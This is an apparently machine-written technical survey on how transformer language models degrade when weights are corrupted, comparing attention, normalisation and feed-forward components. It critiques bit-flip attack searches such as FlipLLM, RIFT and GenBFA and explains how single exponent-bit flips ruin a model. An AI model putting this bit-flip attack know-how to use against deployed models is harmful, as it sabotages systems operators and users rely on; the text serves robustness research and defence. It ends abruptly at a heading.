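# Layer-wise fragility of transformer language models: how attention, normalisation and feed-forward weights respond to errors

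## The parts of a transformer and what it means for one to be fragile

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all such models use the transformer design, a stack of near-identical layers, and their behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. Hardware faults, attackers and ordinary compression can change some of these weights after training. The harm depends partly on where in the model the change occurs, and this variation is called layer-wise fragility.

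If a few parts of a model account for most of the risk, an operator can protect those parts and give the rest little protection. Khalil and Hoque (2025) made roughly this argument in *FlipLLM*. They wrote a program that searches a model for the handful of bits whose corruption does the most damage. It found them mostly in the normalisation and attention components, and rarely in the feed-forward component, which is the largest of the three. In a companion paper, *RIFT*, Khalil, Khaliq and Hoque (2025) put 47.3% of the critical faults in attention and 41.2% in normalisation. To judge whether the risk is this concentrated, one has to know what these components do, how many weights each has and how a computer stores them.

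### One token's path through a block

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token the model looks up one row of its embedding matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024 and that many fault studies use, each row has 4,096 numbers, a count called the model's width. The row is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector to which every later component adds its output.

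The vector then passes through 32 blocks, one after another. Papers in this field use the word "layer" sometimes for a whole block and sometimes for one part of it, so it helps to keep two words apart. A block is one of the numbered units, and a component is a type of part (attention, feed-forward, normalisation, embedding) wherever it sits. Each block does the same things in the same order. It normalises the vector, applies attention, adds the result to the stream, normalises again, applies the feed-forward component and adds again:

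$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}_1(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{Norm}_2(x'))$$

Components add to the residual stream and never overwrite it, so a wrong value that enters in block 3 remains through the next 29 blocks unless one of them happens to cancel it.

Normalisation brings the vector to a standard size. Llama models use a version called RMSNorm, which divides every coordinate by the root mean square of all of them and then multiplies by a learned number, the gain $g_i$:

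$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $d$ is the width and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The older LayerNorm, used in GPT-2, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation instead. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, think this difference affects how well a model absorbs errors. Both versions limit how large an error can be after normalisation. Suppose a fault makes one coordinate of the stream enormous. The root mean square is then almost entirely due to that coordinate, so before the gain it comes out at about 64, the square root of 4,096, however large it was. The other 4,095 coordinates come out close to zero, and the information they carried is lost.

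Attention moves information between tokens. Three matrices, the query, key and value projections, turn each normalised vector $u$ into a query $q = W_Q u$, a key $k = W_K u$ and a value $v = W_V u$. The token at position $t$ compares its query with the keys of all tokens up to and including itself, and takes a weighted average of their values. For a single attention head, which is one of several such comparisons running side by side:

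$$\alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad \mathrm{Attn}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t}\alpha_{ts}\,v_s$$

The head width $d_h$ is 128 in Llama 3.1 8B. The model also rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which the formula omits. With several heads, the output projection $W_O$ acts on their concatenated results. An error in a value or output weight changes the result in proportion to its size. Query and key weights act inside an exponential, so an error there can shift attention from one token to another.

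The feed-forward component works on each token separately. Current models mostly use a gated form, which *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives for a Llama-style model as

$$\mathrm{FF}(u) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\left[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,u) \odot W_{\mathrm{up}}\,u\right]$$

where $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The gate and up projections widen the vector from 4,096 to 14,336 numbers, and the down projection brings it back to 4,096 for the residual stream.

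After the last block, the model applies one more normalisation. The output matrix then converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax (the same exponentiate-and-divide step as in attention) turns the scores into probabilities. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the scores as $z = Wh$, where $h$ is the final vector and $W$ is the output matrix, with one row per token.

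### Where the weights are

Meta published the model's dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and multiplying them gives the counts. The model has 32 query heads and 8 key and value heads, so four query heads share each key and value head, and the key and value projections each produce 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers. Attention in one block therefore has two matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and two of 4,096 × 1,024. The published vocabulary size of 128,000 is rounded, so the table uses 128,256, which Chai and colleagues list for the related Llama 3.2 models.

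| Component | Weights per block | Weights in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 41,943,040 | 1.34 billion | 16.7% |
| Feed-forward | 176,160,768 | 5.64 billion | 70.2% |
| Normalisation gains | 8,192 | 266,240 (with the final one) | 0.003% |
| Embedding and output matrix | none | 1.05 billion | 13.1% |

The total is 8.03 billion. Some fault studies ignore the last row. For example, *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) excluded both matrices from its search.

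Only about one weight in 30,000 is a normalisation gain, but changing a gain affects far more of the computation than changing a single matrix entry. For example, the gain on coordinate 7 before attention scales a number that 6,144 query, key and value weights then multiply. Before the feed-forward component, 28,672 weights multiply the scaled number. Doubling one gain has exactly the same effect as doubling all the matrix weights that multiply its output.

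### How a computer stores a weight, and what one flipped bit does

Two storage formats recur in the experiments. Models usually come out of training in BF16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits that encode a number $E$, and seven fraction bits that encode a number $m$. For ordinary values,

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times (1 + m/128)$$

Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by less than 1%, and flipping the sign bit turns 0.02 into −0.02. Flipping an exponent bit can change the weight far more. For a weight of 0.02, $E$ is 121, or 01111001 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111001, or 249. This raises the exponent by 128, which multiplies the weight by $2^{128}$ and turns 0.02 into roughly $6.8 \times 10^{36}$.

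A gain between 1 and 2 has an exponent of 127, or 01111111, so the same flip makes all eight bits ones. The format reserves that pattern for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), which marks an invalid result. A gain of exactly 1 becomes infinite, and any other gain in the range becomes NaN. Any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN, so after the next matrix multiplication every coordinate of every token is invalid. This failure comes from the number format, not from normalisation, and a feed-forward weight of 1.3 would cause it too, if the matrix had one. Above 2, the top exponent bit is already a one, and flipping it shrinks the weight to almost zero.

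The same bit flip can have very different effects even between floating-point formats. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) works through an example in FP16, which has 16 bits, like BF16, but uses only five for the exponent. Flipping the top exponent bit in FP16 turns 0.5 into 32,768. The same flip in BF16 gives about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

Bit flips have much milder effects on weights stored as eight-bit integers (INT8). Software picks a step size for the matrix and rounds each weight to a whole number of steps. Wang and colleagues use a step of $\Delta = \max|W|/127$, so the weight with the largest magnitude becomes 127 or −127. The top bit of the integer counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32 and so on down to 1. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is about 0.0063 and a weight of 0.02 rounds to 3 steps. Flipping its top bit changes it to 3 − 128 = −125 steps, or −0.79. A top-bit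 flip always shifts a weight by 128 steps, just over the size of the largest weight in the matrix. An INT8 flip therefore cannot produce infinities, but it does more harm in a matrix with one unusually large weight, because that weight makes the step larger for all the others.

Software that converts a model to 8 bits often converts only the large matrices. Guo and colleagues point out that the widely used BitsAndBytes library leaves normalisation gains in floating point because they take up almost no memory. This complicates comparisons between components, since a "top-bit flip" in such a model can cause a bounded error in an attention matrix but an error of 38 orders of magnitude in a gain.

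### Where wrong weights come from

Memory faults are accidental, as when a temperature or voltage fluctuation or a high-energy particle changes a stored bit. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Coelho, Sadati and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of particles by putting AI chips in neutron, proton and heavy-ion beams. In a deliberate flip, an attacker exploits a physical weakness of memory chips, the best known being Rowhammer, to change bits that the attacker has no permission to write. Rounding comes from quantisation, which stores weights in fewer bits, and it adds a small error to almost every weight. Tampering targets a particular behaviour. The method in *TFL* (2026), for example, changes a model's answers to selected prompts while avoiding widespread damage to its other answers.

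These sources of error differ in how large the errors are and in what determines their location. A cosmic particle is more likely to hit weights that occupy more memory, in direct proportion, so in Llama 3.1 8B seven in ten hits would land in the feed-forward component. An attacker targets the most damaging location that a search can find.

### MMLU and perplexity

Most of the experiments measure damage in one of two ways. The first is accuracy on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test with more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The prompt usually includes five solved examples before each question. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

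A broken model can still score far below 25%, depending on how answers are marked. Guo and colleagues require the model's output to match the right answer exactly, so a damaged model that prints a blank line instead of a letter gets no credit, and many of theirs score 0.00. Khalil and Hoque describe accuracies of around 0.2% as near-random chance, but these are far below chance. The model had probably stopped producing letters at all.

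The alternative is to compare only the probabilities of A, B, C and D and take the highest. The results of Wang and colleagues make sense only if they scored answers this way. They flipped single bits in Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model that scores 47.1% when intact. After 60 of the 64 flips chosen by one search method, the model's preferred output was not one of the four letters on at least 90% of the questions. Yet 63 of the 64 flips reduced its accuracy by less than half. A ruined model scores near 25% under this method but would score near zero under exact match.

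The 25% floor also distorts comparisons between models. Falling to chance removes 47% of Llama-2-7B's accuracy but 61% of Mistral-7B's, which starts at 64.1%. In the same experiment, 62 of 64 flips reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy by at least half, compared with one of 64 for Llama-2-7B. Much of this apparent difference in robustness may come from the difference in starting accuracy.

Perplexity, the other common measure, needs no questions. The experimenter feeds the model ordinary text, often a set of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2, and records the probability $p$ that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For $N$ tokens,

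$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Wang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.43 for the undamaged Llama-2-7B, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about eight equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size, which is 128,256 for Llama 3.1. A damaged model can have an even higher perplexity if it is confident and wrong.

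Perplexity changes even when damage is too small to alter any MMLU answer, and it has no chance level at which further damage stops showing. However, a damaged model's perplexity means little without the undamaged model's for comparison. Some undamaged image-and-text models built on Gemma-2-2B have perplexities of 97 to 178 on WikiText-2, a level that would indicate serious damage in Llama-2-7B.

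### Fragile to what?

When one weight changes slightly, the model's error rises by approximately the slope of the error with respect to that weight, multiplied by the distance the weight moves. Guo and colleagues rank candidate bits by this product. The approximation fails for changes as large as an exponent flip, but it separates two causes of apparent fragility. A component may be fragile because the model's output depends steeply on its weights, or it may only look fragile because its storage format, or the size of its largest weight, lets a single bit flip move its weights a long way.

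Whether a layer counts as fragile depends just as much on how many errors it receives and where they fall. Khalil and Hoque destroyed Llama 3.1 8B with five chosen flips in the layer their search had found most sensitive, but 10,000 flips at random places in that layer lowered the model's MMLU score only from 69.9% to 67.5%.

Injecting the same number of faults into two components also tests them unequally if the components differ in size. Ten thousand wrong weights are 3.8% of all the normalisation gains in Llama 3.1 8B but less than 0.0002% of its feed-forward weights. If the same 10,000 faults fell at random over the whole model, the chance of at least one hitting a gain would be about 28%. Even a long study of random faults could therefore make normalisation faults look harmless because so few occurred.

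A statement that one component is more fragile than another is meaningless unless it specifies the kind of perturbation, its size, how its location is chosen and how harm is measured. Khalil and Hoque specify all four. They flip as few top bits as possible, at the worst places their search could find, and measure the harm on MMLU. Their claim is therefore about deliberate attacks. It might also hold for small errors spread over whole matrices or for random faults, but establishing that would take other experiments.

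## Fault searches that point to attention and normalisation

Khalil and Hoque inferred that attention and normalisation are fragile from the locations of the bits that their search program, FlipLLM, selected, without comparing components directly. How far this supports a general claim depends on which weights the program could search, how it ranked them and what counted as model failure.

### How FlipLLM chooses its bits

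The program begins by scoring every weight in a layer. Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *GenBFA*, had used a similar score for an earlier search. It combines the size of a weight with its gradient, which is the slope of the model's error with respect to that weight:

$$S_i = \alpha\,\frac{|\nabla w_i|}{\lVert\nabla W\rVert_2} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{|w_i|}{\lVert W\rVert_2}$$

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of squares over all weights in the layer. Dividing by this value puts gradients and weight sizes on a comparable scale. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, the two terms count equally.

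FlipLLM then flips the top bit of the 0.1% of weights with the highest scores, measures accuracy on a sample of 570 questions and restores the weights. It does this for each layer, and from then on it searches only the layer whose flips gave the lowest accuracy.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning to cut down the set of flips in that one layer. A program tries actions and learns from a reward which ones to repeat. Each action adds a weight to the set, removes one or swaps one for another, and the reward depends on the accuracy lost per flipped bit. The search ends after 50 rounds.

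Khalil and Hoque ran it on four models, all with weights stored as eight-bit integers. GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.1 8B are ordinary language models. The third, which they call DeepSeek-V2 7B, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each block has several alternative feed-forward components and a token passes through only a few of them. The fourth, LLaVA 1.6, answers questions about images, so they tested it on the VQAv2 dataset instead of MMLU.

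| Model | Intact | After the chosen flips | After 10,000 random flips in the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.9% | 0.21% (5 flips) | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 71.3% | 0.19% (6 flips) | 69.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 30.5% | 0.35% (5 flips) | 29.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 78.2% | 0.5% (7 flips) | 77.8% |

Llama's accuracy returned to 69.8% when error-correcting memory repaired the chosen bits, which shows that they matter. Five flips is only an upper bound on the minimum needed to ruin Llama, because the number depends on the search. A greedy search, which always takes the step with the best immediate result, stopped at 15 flips, and Guo and colleagues had already ruined the same model with one.

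Khalil and Hoque report that in the first stage on Llama 3.1 8B, faults in layers with normalisation and attention weights reduced accuracy the most, while faults in layers made up mainly of feed-forward weights reduced it little. The final sets in all four models lay mainly in normalisation or in the query, key, value and output projections. The search "rarely selected" feed-forward weights, though Khalil and Hoque give no counts.

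The percentages come from RIFT, which the same group presented at the Design, Automation and Test in Europe conference in 2026. RIFT uses the same score and the same kind of reinforcement learning, but it ranks all of a model's weights in a single list and can combine flips from different places. Khalil and colleagues ran it 15 times on each of the three language models and needed 5.4 flips on average. The conference text confirms that 47.3% of the critical faults were in attention and 41.2% in normalisation. The search covered attention, feed-forward and normalisation weights, so feed-forward weights should account for the other 11.5%.

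RIFT is a poor check on FlipLLM, however, because the two papers seem to share some of their runs. Both report that a search on Llama 3.1 8B needs 7.1 flips when it ranks weights by size alone, 6.4 by gradient alone and 5.0 by both. Khalil and colleagues also cite two papers from 2017 and 2018 as support, but neither tested a large language model. They acknowledge that older frameworks in this field dealt with networks of millions of weights, not billions.

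### Critical faults per weight

Attention and normalisation account for similar shares of the critical faults, but attention has about 5,000 times as many weights in Llama 3.1 8B. Normalisation therefore has thousands of times as many critical faults per weight.

| Component | Share of critical faults | Share of weights in Llama 3.1 8B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 47.3% | 16.7% | 2.8 |
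| Normalisation | 41.2% | 0.0033% | about 12,400 |
| Feed-forward | 11.5% | 70.2% | 0.16 |

If these figures are right, a randomly chosen attention weight is about 17 times as likely to be critical as a randomly chosen feed-forward weight, and a randomly chosen normalisation gain is about 76,000 times as likely.

These ratios are only illustrative, because Khalil and colleagues pooled the three models and published no separate breakdown for any of them. The models distribute their weights quite differently. In GPT-2 Large, attention holds about 30% of the weights, so a 47.3% share of faults would be only about 1.5 times its share of weights. The ratio for normalisation would be about 3,400, smaller than for Llama but still very large. The evidence that attention is unusually fragile is therefore much weaker than the evidence for normalisation, and a moderate bias in the search could produce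 attention's higher share of faults.

It is also unclear how many faults the percentages describe. If they come from the 45 runs, at 5.4 flips each, they cover about 243 flips. Many of those would be repeats, since every run on a model starts from the same ranking. Fifteen runs that agree show that the search is stable, but they add little evidence about where a model is fragile.

### The ranking favours gains

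RIFT calculates the denominators of its score over the whole model, so it ranks gains directly against matrix weights. Training usually starts with gains at 1 and matrix weights at a few hundredths or less. In the half of the score based on size, a gain of 0.5 counts 25 times as much as a weight of 0.02. This difference is only weak evidence about damage, because flipping the top bit in an eight-bit matrix changes large and small weights by the same amount.

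The gradient half favours gains for a better reason. A gain $g_i$ and the matrix weights $W_{ji}$ that multiply its output affect the model only through their products, so their slopes obey

$$g_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_i} = \sum_j W_{ji}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ji}}$$

where $L$ is the model's error. The sum has one term for each of the thousands of matrix weights that the gain feeds. Some terms cancel, but one gain can still gather much of their combined influence. This part of the score picks up real sensitivity.

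RIFT keeps only the top of the ranked list, and its reinforcement-learning stage chooses among those candidates. Khalil and colleagues note that this cut already limits the candidates to particular components. Part of the 47-to-41 split therefore existed before RIFT flipped any bits. Khalil and colleagues also gave extra points to weights in heavily used regions of memory, but they don't say how many or which components benefited.

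RIFT's paper includes two searches that omit the ranking, which can show how much the ranking matters. In one, the reinforcement-learning stage started from randomly chosen weights. It needed 890 rounds instead of 50, but it ended with 5.2 flips, almost the same as the full method. If the random weights were drawn from the whole model, about four in five were feed-forward weights and only one in 26,000 was a normalisation gain. Roughly five matrix weights would then be enough to ruin Llama 3.1 8B, without any errors in the gains. The paper does not give the locations of these weights.

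The other is random injection, with about 120,000 trials. According to Khalil and colleagues, it found 65.3% of the critical fault scenarios. With one fault per trial, it would have hit about five normalisation gains in a model like Llama 3.1 8B. But on their own split only 58.8% of critical faults lie outside normalisation, so random injection found more than it should have been able to reach. The figure also conflicts with FlipLLM's paper, where Khalil and Hoque put the chance of hitting their five bits at random at about $10^{-48}$ and call random discovery effectively impossible. It isn't obvious how anyone could calculate the 65.3%, since that requires knowing the total number of critical scenarios, and these papers describe finding them all as intractable.

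### What counts as a critical fault

Khalil and colleagues call a fault critical if it removes more than 90% of a model's accuracy, which for Llama 3.1 8B means a score below 7%. A model that answered "A" to every question would still get about 25%, so a fault that made Llama do this would not count as critical.

Their definition thus admits only faults that stop the model from giving valid answers. The final scores of about 0.2% are consistent with this, as is a remark in *SilentStriker* (2025), a paper on less conspicuous attacks, that the flips found by GenBFA make a model print gibberish. RIFT's split shows where a few flips destroy the output altogether. Damage that leaves a model fluent but wrong might come from flips in different places, and for many users it would be worse because nobody would notice it at once.

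The intact models' scores raise a separate doubt. Khalil and Hoque report that GPT-2 Large scores 30.5% on MMLU and 26.8% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version in which most questions have ten options and guessing earns about 10%. A 2019 model that barely beats guessing on the easier test seems unlikely to score more than twice the guessing rate on the harder one. "DeepSeek-V2 7B" is also difficult to identify, because DeepSeek released V2 with 236 billion weights and a Lite version with about 16 billion.

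### What FlipLLM means by a layer

FlipLLM's first stage flips a fixed 0.1% of each layer, so the number of flips depends on what a layer is. It can't be a whole block. All 32 blocks of Llama 3.1 8B have the same make-up, 81% feed-forward, and Khalil and Hoque contrast layers dominated by feed-forward weights with layers that are not. Suppose instead that each matrix and each gain vector is a layer of its own:

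| Layer | Weights | 0.1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Gain vector | 4,096 | 4 |
| Key or value projection | 4,194,304 | 4,194 |
| Query or output projection | 16,777,216 | 16,777 |
| Gate, up or down projection | 58,720,256 | 58,720 |

If a layer is one matrix or one vector, the layer that the search selected in Llama 3.1 8B was not a gain vector, because the comparison with random faults flipped 10,000 top bits in that layer and a gain vector has only 4,096. A set of five flips could not have come from a gain vector either, because the vector would have supplied only four candidates. Khalil and Hoque made the random comparison for all four models, and it also rules out a gain vector in GPT-2 Large, where each vector has 1,280 gains. On this reading, every final set lay in a matrix, and the evidence about normalisation comes only from the first stage.

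"Layer" could also mean a component together with the normalisation gains in front of it. That would fit the paper's description of the most sensitive layers as "containing normalization and attention projection weights". But feed-forward layers would then contain gains too, so a fall in accuracy could come from either the gains or the matrices. Only separate counts for the gains and the matrices could show which caused it.

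Under either meaning, the final sets cover very few places. The search selects one layer per run, so four models with two tests each would give at most eight layers. With so few selections, "rarely selected" is weak evidence about a component.

A feed-forward matrix received 58,720 flips and a key projection received 4,194, so the difference in flip counts should have made the feed-forward component look worse and does not explain the result. If 58,720 well-chosen flips really did little harm, that would be strong evidence of robustness.

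Some other numbers in the paper do not fit the procedure, though. Khalil and Hoque give the search space for Llama 3.1 8B as 8,000 weights, which they say is 0.1% of the model, but 0.1% of 8 billion is 8 million. Their search spaces for all three language models are one millionth of the total weights. The 8,000 figure isn't 0.1% of any single matrix in Llama 3.1 8B either.

The second stage has a similar problem. It starts with all the candidates flipped and changes one weight per round for 50 rounds, so it could reduce 8,000 flips to 7,950, but not to five. Perhaps each round had many steps, as in RIFT, where the search starts from an empty set.

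The printed reward is negative, $-(1-\mathrm{acc})/n$ for $n$ flips, so a program that maximised it would avoid damaging the model. RIFT's pseudocode saves a new set only if its reward is lower than the best so far, which starts at minus infinity, so as printed it would never save anything. These are probably errors in the write-up, because the reported sets do ruin the models. Checking this would require the code, which Khalil and Hoque said they would release once the paper was accepted.

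### Whether the gains had eight bits

Khalil and Hoque say they evaluated all models with eight-bit integer weights. If this includes the normalisation gains, flipping a gain's top bit has a limited effect. For example, in a gain vector whose largest value is 1, a gain of 0.5 becomes about −0.5. If the gains stayed in BF16, flipping the top exponent bit would make the same gain extremely large, and normalisation would look fragile mainly because of its number format.

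There are hints that the gains were not stored in eight bits. For its storage format, RIFT's paper cites the method behind BitsAndBytes, a library that leaves gains in floating point. The forerunner probably used similar software. Das and colleagues give three flipped bits as $4.129 \times 10^{-9}$% of Llama 3 8B, which has the same dimensions as Llama 3.1 8B. That implies a total of about 72.6 billion bits, which matches storing the attention and feed-forward matrices in eight bits per weight and the embedding and output matrices in 16. Eight bits for every weight would give 64.2 billion. The gains are too few to affect the total, but software that leaves embeddings in 16 bits normally leaves gains in 16 bits too.

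In FlipLLM's experiments, however, accuracy hardly changed after one or two of the chosen flips and collapsed at the fourth or fifth. An exponent flip in a gain would usually ruin a model on its own, so the first flips were probably not of this kind. The gains may have been in eight bits after all, or the program may have flipped their sign bit, which is literally the top bit of a BF16 number. Or the final sets may have contained no gains. The 41.2% means something different in each case, and the papers do not include enough detail to determine which is correct.

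### Where GenBFA's three bits were

GenBFA was the first of these searches to show how few bit flips can disable a large model. Das and colleagues flipped three bits in Llama 3 8B with eight-bit weights, which lowered its MMLU score from 67.3% to 0% and raised its perplexity from 12.6 to 472,000. That perplexity is more than three times the vocabulary size, so the damaged model did worse than uniform guessing. Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) later published a journal version called *AttentionBreaker*.

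That name and a diagram of an error spreading from a query weight suggest that the three bits were in attention, but the numbers in a worked example suggest that they were not.

Like FlipLLM, GenBFA ranks the layers, picks one and shrinks a set of flips inside it. It measures damage by the model's loss instead of its accuracy, and shrinks the set with an evolutionary method that keeps the best of many random variations. A layer here must be a single matrix or something of similar size, because Das and colleagues say that layers have between 100,000 and 100 million weights. A whole block has 218 million, and a gain vector has far fewer than 100,000.

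In the example, flipping the top bits of 5,872 weights in the most sensitive layer raised the error to the chosen threshold of 8. If the error is the usual average log-probability, a value of 8 corresponds to a perplexity of about 3,000. The evolutionary stage then reduced the number of flips from 5,872 to three.

The number 5,872 is 0.01% of the weights in one of this model's feed-forward matrices, rounded down. Das and colleagues tried rates from 0.0001% to 10%, and 0.01% is a natural value to include. To get 5,872 from an attention matrix, they would have needed a rate of 0.035% or 0.14%. They describe the set as 0.8% of the layer, but no layer in the model has the 734,000 weights this would require. Most likely, GenBFA's most sensitive layer was a gate, up or down projection, and all three bits were in it.

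If so, the results of the two searches conflict. In GenBFA, 5,872 flips in a feed-forward matrix did severe damage, while in FlipLLM ten times as many flips did little in a matrix of the same size, even though they were chosen by nearly the same score in a closely related model. Khalil and Hoque also ran their own version of GenBFA on Llama 3.1 8B, where five flips reduced accuracy to 0.20%, but they do not say which component those flips were in.

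Both groups may still be right about the bits they found. Guo and colleagues found up to 39 bits in Llama 3.1 8B that can each ruin the model on their own. A search that stops after finding one such bit can end in attention, normalisation or a feed-forward matrix, depending on how it ranks candidates. Its result is good evidence that the component where it stopped is fragile, but much weaker evidence that the other components are robust.

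## Comparing components under perturbations of equal size

The direct way to compare components is to damage each one by the same amount and measure the result. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, did this with a small translation transformer, five years before FlipLLM. They found that normalisation was the most sensitive component, as the later fault searches did, but that attention was among the most robust, which disagrees with those searches. Some of the disagreement may arise because "the same amount" can be defined in different ways. A gain vector and a feed-forward matrix differ so much in the number and size of their weights that no experiment can make the damage equal in every respect.

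### Worst-case and average damage

Sun and colleagues describe a perturbation as a vector $a$ with one entry for each of the $k$ weights under test. They restrict it in two ways:

$$\lVert a\rVert_0 \le n, \qquad \lVert a\rVert_p = \epsilon$$

The first condition allows at most $n$ weights to change. The second fixes the size of the change, and $p$ determines how that size is measured. With $p=2$, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With $p=\infty$, it is the largest single change, so all $n$ weights can each change by the full $\epsilon$.

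For a small perturbation, the change in the model's loss is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx a^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a^\top H a$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Each diagonal entry of $H$ is the curvature along one weight, and the sum of these entries is the trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$.

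Take $p=2$ and let every weight change. The first term is largest when $a$ points in the same direction as the gradient, and it then equals $\epsilon$ times the gradient's length $G$. If the direction is random, each entry of $a$ is as likely to be positive as negative, so the first term averages zero. In the second term the products of different entries also average zero, while each squared entry averages $\epsilon^2/k$. This gives

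$$\Delta L_{\text{worst}} \approx \epsilon G, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta L_{\text{random}}] \approx \frac{\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{2k}$$

Halving the perturbation halves the worst-case damage but cuts the average damage to a quarter. The number of weights appears only in the formula for average damage. Spreading the same total noise over more weights makes random errors less harmful, but it does not protect against an attacker, who can choose the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

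In a single random trial, the first term typically has size $\epsilon G/\sqrt{k}$, which is 1/64 of the worst case for a gain vector of 4,096 weights and about 1/7,663 for a feed-forward matrix of 58.7 million. A random test therefore comes much closer to the worst case in a small component than in a large one. A large matrix can pass many random trials even if an error of the same size in some other direction would be very harmful.

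Sun and colleagues compared worst-case and random perturbations on a language model with an older, recurrent design. They estimated that the worst perturbation of a given size would raise the loss by 0.044. Of 10,000 random perturbations of that size, 99.5% changed the loss by less than 0.00007. The translation model behaved similarly. It originally scored 35.33 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. Moving every weight by 0.01 in a random direction lowered the score to 34.82, while moving every weight by 0.01 in the direction of its slope lowered it to 0.17.

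Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found the same contrast in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models of similar size. When they added random noise to all the weights, benchmark scores barely changed up to a certain noise level and then collapsed. Along the worst direction they could find, every score collapsed at the smallest step they tried. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three models, they calculated with 99% confidence that, at a noise level of 0.01, over 90% of random directions leave its score on a safety test exactly unchanged.

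The flat region was wider in larger models and barely visible in one with half a billion weights, so tests on a small model may overstate how much random noise hurts a large one. Chen and colleagues found the flat region when they marked answers right or wrong, but measures based on the probabilities of the answers changed smoothly. They perturbed whole models, so their results do not show which components are more fragile.

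### Ten weights in a translation model

For the component test, Sun and colleagues used a transformer that translates German into English. Its six encoder blocks read the German sentence, and its six decoder blocks write the English one. They changed one component at a time, moving the ten weights with the steepest slopes by 0.2 each in the direction that raised the loss.

Normalisation was the most sensitive component. Sun and colleagues suggest that a slight change in scaling there could disturb the whole network. Embeddings were relatively robust, which they attribute to each row belonging to one token, so that ten changed weights affect at most ten tokens. Attention was also relatively robust, which they call "intriguing" but do not explain. This implies that the feed-forward component was more sensitive than attention, the reverse of what Khalil and Hoque later reported. Sun and colleagues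 present the results as a colour map without numbers, so it is hard to judge how large the differences were.

A shift of 0.2 is a fifth of a gain of 1 but several times a typical matrix weight, so the test favours normalisation by changing the gains much less relative to their size. It also penalises normalisation by changing a larger share of its weights. The model is 512 numbers wide in its standard configuration, so ten weights are 2% of a gain vector but only 0.004% of a 512 × 512 attention matrix.

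The result for normalisation may not carry over fully to current models either. By default, the software that Sun and colleagues used places normalisation after each addition to the residual stream. If they kept that default, a faulty gain rescaled the stream itself. In Llama models, a gain inside a block rescales only the input to one component and leaves the stream itself unchanged. The older model's normalisation also has learned offsets, and the experiment did not separate these from the gains.

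The measured damage from changing ten attention weights was real, but changing others could have done more, because of how the test chose them. Sun and colleagues prove that following the slopes finds nearly the worst perturbation, but only if the perturbation is small enough and the loss is convex nearby, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. When the limit applies to each weight separately, as it did here, their error bound grows with $\epsilon\sqrt{nk}$, and a shift of 0.2 is not obviously small by that standard. Query and key weights also act inside an exponential, so their slopes at the starting point may be a poor guide to larger changes.

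Sun and colleagues also compared blocks at different depths. They changed 100 weights in one block at a time, this time fixing the total size of the change ($p=2$). At a total size of 2, the BLEU scores were:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 35.3 | 27.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 32.9 | 0.05 |
| Decoder | 33.9 | 33.1 | 32.1 | 31.0 | 32.0 | 2.0 |

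They conclude that upper decoder blocks are less robust, and suggest that this is because those blocks determine the output words. The table supports this for the last block, but the other five differ by less than three points. At a total perturbation size of 5 the pattern is even less regular, with the second block scoring 0.1 and the fifth 3.2. The encoder shows no steady trend, but its fifth block withstood a perturbation that made the blocks on either side fail.

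These numbers come from one small model trained on 160,000 sentences. Other training runs would be needed to tell whether the encoder's third block is fragile because of its position or by chance. Current language models also have no separate encoder, so only the decoder has a close counterpart in them.

### What to hold equal

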